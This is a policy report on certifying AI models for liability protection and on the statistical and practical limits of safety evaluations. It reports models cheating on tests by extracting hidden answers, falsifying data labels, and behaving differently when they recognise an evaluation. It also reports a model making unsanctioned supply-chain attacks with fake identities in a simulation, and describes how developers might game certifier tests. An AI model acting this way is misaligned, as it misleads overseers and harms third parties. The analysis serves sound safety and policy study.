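*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) also makes an economic case for legal protection. In its model, courts sometimes hold safe companies liable by mistake, and fear of this deters some of them from operating. Society loses out if their products would have brought benefits that the companies could not charge for. A regulator can reduce this loss by identifying safe companies in advance and lowering their liability, even if it makes mistakes too.

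Their model calculates the share of safe companies among those the regulator clears in the same way as the formula above. Lowering liability is worthwhile if the regulator clears enough safe companies for each unsafe one. In the example with 80% detection, there are 233 acceptable certified models for each flawed one. Protection is then worthwhile if the harm from one flawed model whose developer stops taking precautions is less than 233 times the benefit of encouraging one acceptable model. The ratio is 93 at 50% detection and 4,655 at 99%.

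Suppose the careless developer adds $2 billion of expected harm, which is 10% of $20 billion. At 80% detection, protection is justified only if its benefit averages at least about $9 million per acceptable model. That is not much if fear of lawsuits stops developers from releasing valuable models. But if they would release the models anyway, the benefit is zero and no realistic detection rate justifies protection.

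Schwartzstein and Shleifer recommend full immunity only if an unsafe company does more good than harm even when it takes no precautions. Otherwise, the regulator's approval should reduce damages without eliminating them. They suggest immunity might suit vaccines but not aircraft maintenance. For a model that could help cause a $20 billion disaster, whether immunity is justified depends on the size of the model's benefits, which supporters and opponents of protection would estimate very differently.

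The model leaves out companies that cannot pay, and it assumes that courts can tell without error whether a company took precautions. It also shows that if the regulator announces approval early, an unsafe company that was wrongly approved can stop taking precautions because it knows it is protected. If the finding emerged only at trial, the company would have to prepare for either result.

### How much legal effect each error rate can support

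A certificate needs very little accuracy to be useful as evidence. Acceptable models only have to earn it more often than flawed ones do, which means the detection rate must be higher than the false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 5%, even a detection rate of 20% would make the certificate slightly informative.

A court sees the certificate after a disaster, however, when the model is much more likely to be flawed than it was on the day it passed. Suppose that 2% of models are flawed, and that a flawed model has a 10% chance of contributing to a disaster while an acceptable one has a chance of one in 10,000. After a disaster, a model that nobody had examined would be flawed with a probability of 95%. A certificate with 80% detection reduces this to 81%. A jury can use that information, but it should not decide the case. (A flaw does not prove carelessness either, so the jury has more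 to consider.)

A certificate with greater legal effect must be more accurate, because victims lose more when it is wrong. The next table uses the first section's invented odds for the $20 billion attack. Victims have a 40% chance of winning under ordinary negligence; a presumption halves that chance, and a $1 billion cap doesn't change it. Suppose also that p is 2%, f is 5%, and the legislature will accept an average loss to victims of $1 million per certificate, compared with ordinary negligence.

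| Legal effect | Expected loss to victims per flawed certified model | Flawed certificates the legislature can accept | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | $400 million | 1 in 400 | 88.3% |
| $1 billion cap | $760 million | 1 in 760 | 93.9% |
| Immunity | $800 million | 1 in 800 | 94.2% |

The cap and immunity need almost the same detection rate because the cap already removes nearly all of the expected liability for an attack this large. Immunity also removes liability for smaller harms. If each flawed model had a 50% chance of causing a separate $1 billion loss, the required rate would rise to 95.3% for immunity and 90.7% for a presumption, but stay at 93.9% for the cap. An exception for gross negligence would slightly lower the rate required for immunity.

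These percentages depend on guesses. If 20% of submitted models were flawed, for example, all three legal effects would need a detection rate of about 99% or more. The table also leaves out any extra disasters that happen because protected developers take less care. Including them would raise the requirements, particularly for a cap and immunity.

A certificate that creates a presumption can be less accurate than one that grants immunity, but only if victims have a real chance of overturning the presumption. If they could almost never overturn it, the certificate would have to be nearly as accurate as one that grants immunity.

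### Why protection can make the tests worse

The error rates in these calculations are fixed, but developers would respond to a certificate that saved them money. With the same invented odds, a $1 billion cap would save a developer $760 million in expected liability if its model were flawed, assuming the developer could have paid the damages in full. If the model were acceptable, the cap would save less than $1 million. Developers who suspect their models are flawed therefore have the most reason to seek a certificate. Under a voluntary scheme such as Ball's, flawed models could make up a larger share of submissions than of all models in the industry.

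Some developers would respond by fixing the flaws, which is what the scheme is for. But it may be cheaper to fix only the behaviour that the certifier tests. A developer could train its model to refuse the kinds of harmful request in the test without stopping it from complying with the same requests in a different form. The model would be nearly as dangerous as before, but the certifier would be less likely to notice.

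Repeated attempts at certification have a similar effect. If a certifier catches a flawed model 80% of the time, and the developer can resubmit it with trivial changes, the model has only a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, if the attempts are independent. The share of certified models that are flawed then rises from 0.43% to about 1%. Going to three different certifiers would give the developer the same advantage, unless the certifiers shared their results.

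Certifiers can make their tests harder to game by keeping them secret, changing them often and counting failed attempts. They can also plant flaws to measure what share their auditors find. But auditors would probably find a smaller share once a pass was worth hundreds of millions of dollars than they did in a trial where nobody had money at stake. Certifiers would have to keep measuring that share after the liability protection took effect, using models whose developers were trying hard to pass.

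## What can clean test results show about rare and unknown failures?

A certifier's detection rate depends on how often a flawed model fails. Almost any test will expose a model that gives an attacker real help in half of all attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations typically contain only hundreds or thousands of queries, so a model that gives such help once in a million attempts will usually pass.

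With n trials and a failure rate of q, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If the failure rate is one in a million, 100,000 trials have about a 10% chance of revealing a failure. In the earlier example, a $1 billion liability cap needed a detection rate of about 94%. Detecting a flaw this rare at that rate would take 2.8 million trials.

### The rule of three

Usually the certifier does not know the failure rate and has to infer it from the test. Suppose the model fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

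(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 100,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If the model receives 100 million relevant requests a day, the clean result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures a day.

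| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per day at that rate, with 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every ten days |

A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the one-in-a-billion claim would need 4.7 billion trials. The developer will want to fix the fault and continue the count. But the fix changes the model, so the earlier clean trials no longer describe it exactly.

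### Why engineers doubted that tests could prove extreme reliability

Aviation engineers faced the same problem when computers took over flight controls. The best-known requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

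Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for t hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so there is an even chance of a failure in the next t hours. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years.

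By the same formula, a model with 100,000 clean trials has about a 0.1% chance of handling its first 100 million requests without a failure. Someone with good reasons to trust the model could give a much higher figure, but most of their confidence would come from those reasons and very little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program that needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. If the engineers can test it for only a thousand hours, they have to more or less believe it meets that requirement before they start testing.

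Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate less.

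AI developers can avoid part of this problem. Butler and Finelli accept that testing could work for a system that handles few inputs in real use but can process them quickly in a test. They also note that flight systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If generating and grading a short answer cost one cent (an invented figure), 3 billion trials would cost $30 million. That is far less than the $760 million in expected liability that a cap saved the developer of a flawed model in the earlier example.

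Longer tasks would cost more to test. At $5 for each session in which a model works through a task with tools, the same number of trials would cost $15 billion. The results also need grading. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would leave 300,000 answers for people to check, and one that missed half of the real failures would double the upper bound on the failure rate. A rich developer could still afford enough trials for short answers, but making those trials resemble what will happen after release is harder.

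### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Attackers search for prompts that make a model fail, whereas nobody flying an airliner is searching for inputs that make its software fail. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one phrasing in a billion. Ordinary users will hardly ever find it. An attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online, and the failure rate among people who want to cause harm could then rise from almost zero to almost 100% in a day. For misuse, a certifier needs to know how much effort it takes to find a working attack, which a failure rate over random prompts does not measure.

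Attackers can also ask the same question repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any special attack technique. With one answer per request, two of the models each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, one had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and the other to 64%. Two models with the same score in a certifier's test could therefore differ under repeated questioning. Innocent rewording of a request also changed the chance of a harmful answer, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

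Repeating prompts can also make a clean test result look stronger than it is. If 100,000 trials consist of 1,000 prompts run 100 times each, and failure depends mainly on the prompt, the test is closer to 1,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3 in 1,000, a hundred times higher than it would be for 100,000 independent trials. Failures after release also come in clusters, because many customers use the same model and copy prompts from one another. An average of one failure per day could mean almost none for a year, followed by hundreds in a week.

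Test requests may also differ from those users send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to reduce this difference by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing the last answer and having a new model write a replacement. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were off by no more than a factor of two to five.

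That is useful accuracy for common misbehaviour, but for GPT-5.4 the method worked only about as well overall as assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the real rate was 35.2. The error occurred mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the production system closely enough.

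Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, and use through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding agent, Codex. Someone planning a $20 billion cyberattack might well use one of the excluded products. Even in ordinary chat, the researchers say, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

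### Forecasting from near-failures

A clean test can still show how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, even for queries the model answered safely in the test. They then measure how quickly this probability rises among the riskiest queries and extend the trend to a larger number of queries.

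Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluation contains 1,000 queries. The riskiest query in a typical hundred has a one in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in all 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. A tester who took one answer per query would almost certainly see no failures. But the number of zeros in the odds falls from eight to four between 100 queries and 1,000. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a one in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 100,000 a one in ten chance.

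The actual method works the same way. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect a roughly straight line, which the method extends to make its forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested it on Claude models with queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. For the riskiest single query, 72% of forecasts were that close across all the sizes they tried. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

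These results are good for such a difficult problem, but a factor of ten matters for a certificate because it is the difference between expecting one disaster in a century and one in a decade. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little computation, but a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways.

The deployments in the study were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations. A model that receives 100 million queries a day gets 100,000 times as many on its first day as a 1,000-query evaluation contains. Jones and colleagues think their forecasts would work at larger ratios but did not test this. They also assumed that deployment queries came from the same source as evaluation queries, and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers.

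Later tests were less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts that carried a toxicity label, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. Offensive words are much less serious than help with weapons, but these were natural prompts, and every error made a model look safer than it was.

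Such errors can occur when an evaluation misses a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrate this with a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Extrapolating from a test that contained only ordinary attempts could not reveal how the model would respond to the optimised ones.

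To fix this, they train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But they tested models far smaller than frontier models. They also warn that a model trained this way, like one trained to pass a certifier's test, may improve its score without becoming safer. They suggest checking such a model with measurements not used in training.

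Other researchers try to make rare failures happen more often and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues take answers from a deliberately less safe version of a model and adjust for how likely the original model was to give them. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing but requires access to the inside of the model. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It generates artificial prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, and searches near them for worse cases while tracking how unlikely each step was.

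Both methods still depend on the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their probabilities as estimates of how often a failure will happen in real use. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one established search method often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. A certifier who accepted that estimate would give the best score to a model whose failures were hardest to find.

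### Failures that nobody has listed

All of these forecasts start with a failure that somebody has already described, such as leaking a password. A model may also fail in a way that nobody has described. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how often testers will encounter a new type of failure.

Suppose a certifier runs 10,000 varied test sessions and sorts the failures into types. Some types appear many times, and 40 appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

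The reason is that if the 10,000 sessions are put in a random order, the last one has a 0.4% chance of being one of the 40 with a one-off failure, a type that no other session showed. (This assumes that no session contains more than one such failure.) Session 10,001 has almost the same chance of showing a new type, so the certifier should at first expect one about every 250 sessions. This is strong evidence that the list of known failures is incomplete.

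If every type had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero. That would be more reassuring, but it would not show the list was complete, just as a clean test does not show that the failure rate is zero.

The estimate doesn't measure severity, so the next new type of failure could be a formatting error or a way to disable a safety system. The estimate also depends on how the certifier sorts failures into types. If a model can be tricked in French and in German, one certifier might count two types that each appeared once, and another might count one type that appeared twice. The first would estimate a higher chance of a new type.

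More seriously, the estimate covers only failures that the sessions could trigger and the graders could recognise. If a model writes code with a subtle security hole and every grader accepts it, the session counts as clean. If the developer later gives the model access to email or a bank account, the old sessions provide no information about the failures this makes possible. The estimate also assumes that the next session is another random draw, so it does not apply to an attacker who looks for failures the testers missed.

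Williams and colleagues describe one real failure that was not on the list. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. They later found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this "calculator hacking" before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Even after a failure is on the list, it can be hard to predict. They underestimated the frequency of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21.

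### Can design and experience fill the gap?

Safety engineers can reasonably reply that they never relied on tests alone. Nobody could test aircraft software for a billion hours, but people still fly because engineers also understand the design, add safety margins and learn from years of operation.

Aviation regulators have accepted software on this basis. Littlewood and Strigini quote a certification standard that set no numerical targets for software errors, because no available method could support them, and instead gave guidance on good development practice. *Design for Validation* reports that the head of avionics at the British regulator admitted the agency could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, although it had certified the aircraft.

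Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of this approach, and their reasons apply even more strongly to frontier models. An engineer can make a bridge stronger than it needs to be because the load is measurable and the bridge responds to it predictably. Ordinary software has no equivalent of load, since an unusual combination of harmless inputs can make it fail. Jones and colleagues' probabilities are a partial substitute, because they measure how close a query came to producing a failure. But if innocent rewording of a query can change that probability by several orders of magnitude, a certifier cannot treat it as a dependable safety margin.

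Engineers can also keep a design simple, change it in small steps, or prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Developers train a frontier model on enormous amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and each new generation may differ from the last in ways they did not plan. No one can yet write a precise specification of "does not help attackers" for a proof to check. Design arguments work better for the ordinary software around the model. An engineer can show, for example, that a model has no network connection, or that it cannot make a payment without a person's approval. A developer can set out such arguments in a safety case.

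Another solution is to avoid needing an extremely reliable model. British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was called upon. Plants therefore needed separate safety mechanisms. A certifier could limit its claims about AI models in the same way. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 takes only 30,000 trials without a failure.

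An AI developer could then add a monitor that blocks dangerous answers. If the model fails once in 10,000 requests and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in 10 million, provided that the two fail independently, which they may not. In experiments with flight and other critical software, programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. An attacker will look for inputs that defeat both the model and the monitor. One in 10 million is therefore a best case, and certifiers would have to attack the whole system to find out how much higher the real rate is.

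Operating experience can provide a much larger sample than testing. A model with 100 million relevant requests a day handles 3 billion in a month. If none of them led to a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in a billion, which a century of testing could not establish for aircraft software. But the developer has to notice failures to count them, and a criminal who gets useful help from a model will not report it. The record also covers only one version of the model in one period, and it provides little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

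A developer's record with earlier models is weaker evidence still. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. For someone with no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer has released five models without a disaster, the sixth has a 6/7 chance of success and about a 14% chance of failure. Anyone who knows how rare disasters are would choose a lower number, but because of that knowledge, not because of the five releases. The formula also assumes that the sixth model resembles the other five, but developers usually release a new model because it can do things the old ones could not.

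## Do current evaluations measure what a certificate would claim?

Running more trials makes a test result more precise, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. A certificate might state, for example, that a model cannot materially help anyone carry out a major cyberattack. To support that claim, evaluators must have elicited the model's full capabilities, and the model must behave the same way in the test as it will after release. The tasks and scoring must also work as intended, and a second competent team should get roughly the same result. In results that developers and outside evaluators published in 2026, each of these conditions failed at least once, sometimes badly enough to reverse the evaluation's conclusion.

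### When a low score reflects a weak attempt

A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the evaluators failed to bring it out. Evaluators try to avoid the second problem through elicitation, which includes better prompts, more tools, more computation and extra training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable released model, describes its capability results as a lower bound. Longer runs, further training or different software around the model could reveal more ability.

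One of Astra's biology tests shows how much the scoring of refusals can matter. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon. The most common expert answers score 80%, and OpenAI treats a score above that as a warning sign. Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong, and 90% when OpenAI counted them as correct. Those percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers, so leaving the refusals out gives 86%. The same answers put Astra below the threshold on the first method and above it on the other two.

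Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse. OpenAI did so for its most serious biology tests. But a helpful-only version doesn't reliably show the most a model can do. On one task about predicting how proteins work, it scored 0.35, while the ordinary model scored 0.40.

The software around a model, often called a harness, can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. In July, the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, puzzled OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes solving the problem with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but Sol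 solved all six levels with the new harness.

When Astra came out in September, the benchmark's organisers ran it on both kinds of harness. The standard one gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

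| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the standard harness, it did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning, so an evaluator could not assume that more reasoning always brings out more ability.

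ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard one compares models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A certifier worried about misuse mostly needs the Provider Adapter result, since an attacker will use whatever works best. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

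The Sol result comes from games, and a harness may have a smaller effect on other tasks, such as cyberattacks. But the result is worrying for certifiers because the low score looked normal until the developer's own engineers investigated it. An outside certifier with less time and less knowledge of the model might have accepted the score.

### When a model recognises the test

Good elicitation does not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had more than 100 expert contributors, warns that some models can already tell tests from real use and alter their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

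Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100, so the rate appeared to have fallen about 200-fold. But Astra's written reasoning showed that it recognised the evaluation in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 51% at the highest setting. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour do not "provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

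More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, much as Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, and compared what Astra and Sol did next. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

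That check was sensible and makes the improvement more believable, although it can only remove cases in which the model stated its suspicion. Evaluators often examine a surprisingly good result by reading the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor for misbehaviour than Sol's.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated Sol and found that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR considered this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle whether it had, because the evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal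 systems.

A certificate would therefore reward developers for a clean record that METR finds hard to interpret. Ordinary product testing rarely has this difficulty, because most products, such as bridges, perform the same whether or not someone is testing them.

### How the scoring rule can decide the verdict

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR gave Sol its standard set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

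METR then calculated the time horizon in different ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a certifier refused certificates to models with a time horizon above 50 hours (an invented limit), Sol would pass under METR's usual method and fail under the other two.

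None of these methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does legitimate work, but it gives a low score to a model that is skilled at cheating. A certifier worried about cyberattacks could then underestimate the risk, because finding and exploiting bugs is the dangerous skill. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving problems that it avoided. Discarding attempts that involve cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative for METR.

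METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but a certificate based on it would depend largely on OpenAI's own data and on the assumption that Sol was not an unusual jump in capabilities.

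METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval for its published account. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information, and the review did not change its conclusions. Even so, METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

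### When the test itself is broken

A good scoring rule does not help if the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about 18 months to track progress. In each problem, a model must fix a real software fault, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems to remove unfair ones, with three engineers reviewing each problem.

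The review missed many faulty problems. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a problem whose tests required a function called "get_annotation". The problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix could fail.

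That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If models could not solve those problems without recalling the answers, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Any further gains might have come mostly from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. When OpenAI probed models from three developers, each could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, because these had been in its training data.

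In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The two reviews agreed on what was wrong in only 74% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

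Some tests in SWE-bench Pro reject correct work, which lowers scores, while others accept incomplete fixes, which raises them. The best score was 80.3%, but by the lower estimate only 72.6% of the tasks were sound. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed some broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one.

It matters to a certifier whether a faulty test understates or overstates a model's capability. A test that rejects correct work understates it, which could hide a danger. Accepting incomplete work, or using questions whose answers the model has memorised, overstates it and could cause a false alarm. OpenAI uses capability scores in safety and release decisions, and warns that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

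Tests designed for dangerous capabilities have similar faults. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks that memory may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, which suggests that the danger was real even though the first score was unreliable.

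OpenAI also retired a protein test after some unfinished versions of its models worked out how many correct answers each question had from the name of a setting in the test software. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. A certificate issued at Astra's release and based on the original scores would have been in force for almost three weeks before the correction.

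These discoveries may count in the developers' favour. OpenAI found most of the faults itself, published them and replaced some of the tests. It also says AI models now make such faults much easier to find. But many companies had used SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half before OpenAI published this audit, and the replacement it recommended lasted less than five months.

### Do separate evaluators agree?

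An evaluator who repeats a test with the same faulty tasks will get the same wrong answer, so agreement between separate teams is more convincing than repeated results from one team. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got quite different results on whether Astra stays within the limits of its task.

OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and placed a tempting but unauthorised target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

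AISI also simulated difficult cybersecurity tests, but in its version internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the test. These actions included supply-chain attacks, which insert harmful code into software that other people rely on. Astra created fake identities and made useful contributions to a simulated project to gain its developers' trust. Other AI models simulated all the responses, so no real project was at risk.

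OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a later post, AISI reports that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than previous OpenAI models. Both statements may be true, because one test had a planted target and the other offered what looked like the open internet. But a certifier that relied on only one of these tests could have certified that Astra respects its limits or refused to, depending on which test it used.

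A small change in wording also had a large effect. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 runs. Customers can use this finding to write clearer instructions, but a certificate based on the clearer wording would not describe what happens when a customer forgets to include it.

Evaluation awareness can make a bad result as hard to interpret as a good one, and AISI is not sure how to interpret its own result. Astra often suggested in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified errors in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But AISI notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

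Evaluators agree more closely when they use the same questions. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Astra answered 56% correctly, or 63% if refusals count as correct. SecureBio tested an earlier version, left out refusals and reported 58% on its virology test. All three scores are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, roughly the level of an expert at the 80th percentile, so the differences in method did not affect whether Astra crossed it.

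National testing institutes would probably need this degree of standardisation to accept one another's certificates. They would have to agree on the model version, the harness, the questions and how to treat refusals. But if every institute had adopted SWE-bench Pro in the spring of 2026, they would all have shared its faults. Certifiers would need some common tests to check that they can reproduce a result, and some of their own to find what the common ones miss.

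### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers often take precautions before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of them released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra. It rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Astra scored above the warning level on three of four tests, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. On the fourth, Astra scored 45%, below the warning level of 54%, even though OpenAI counted refusals as correct. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, and said that laboratory studies with human participants might change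 its conclusion.

This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, because if the model turns out to be harmless, they will only have inconvenienced some users. But if a developer receives liability protection because tests did not demonstrate a danger, victims bear the losses from any danger the tests were too weak to find.

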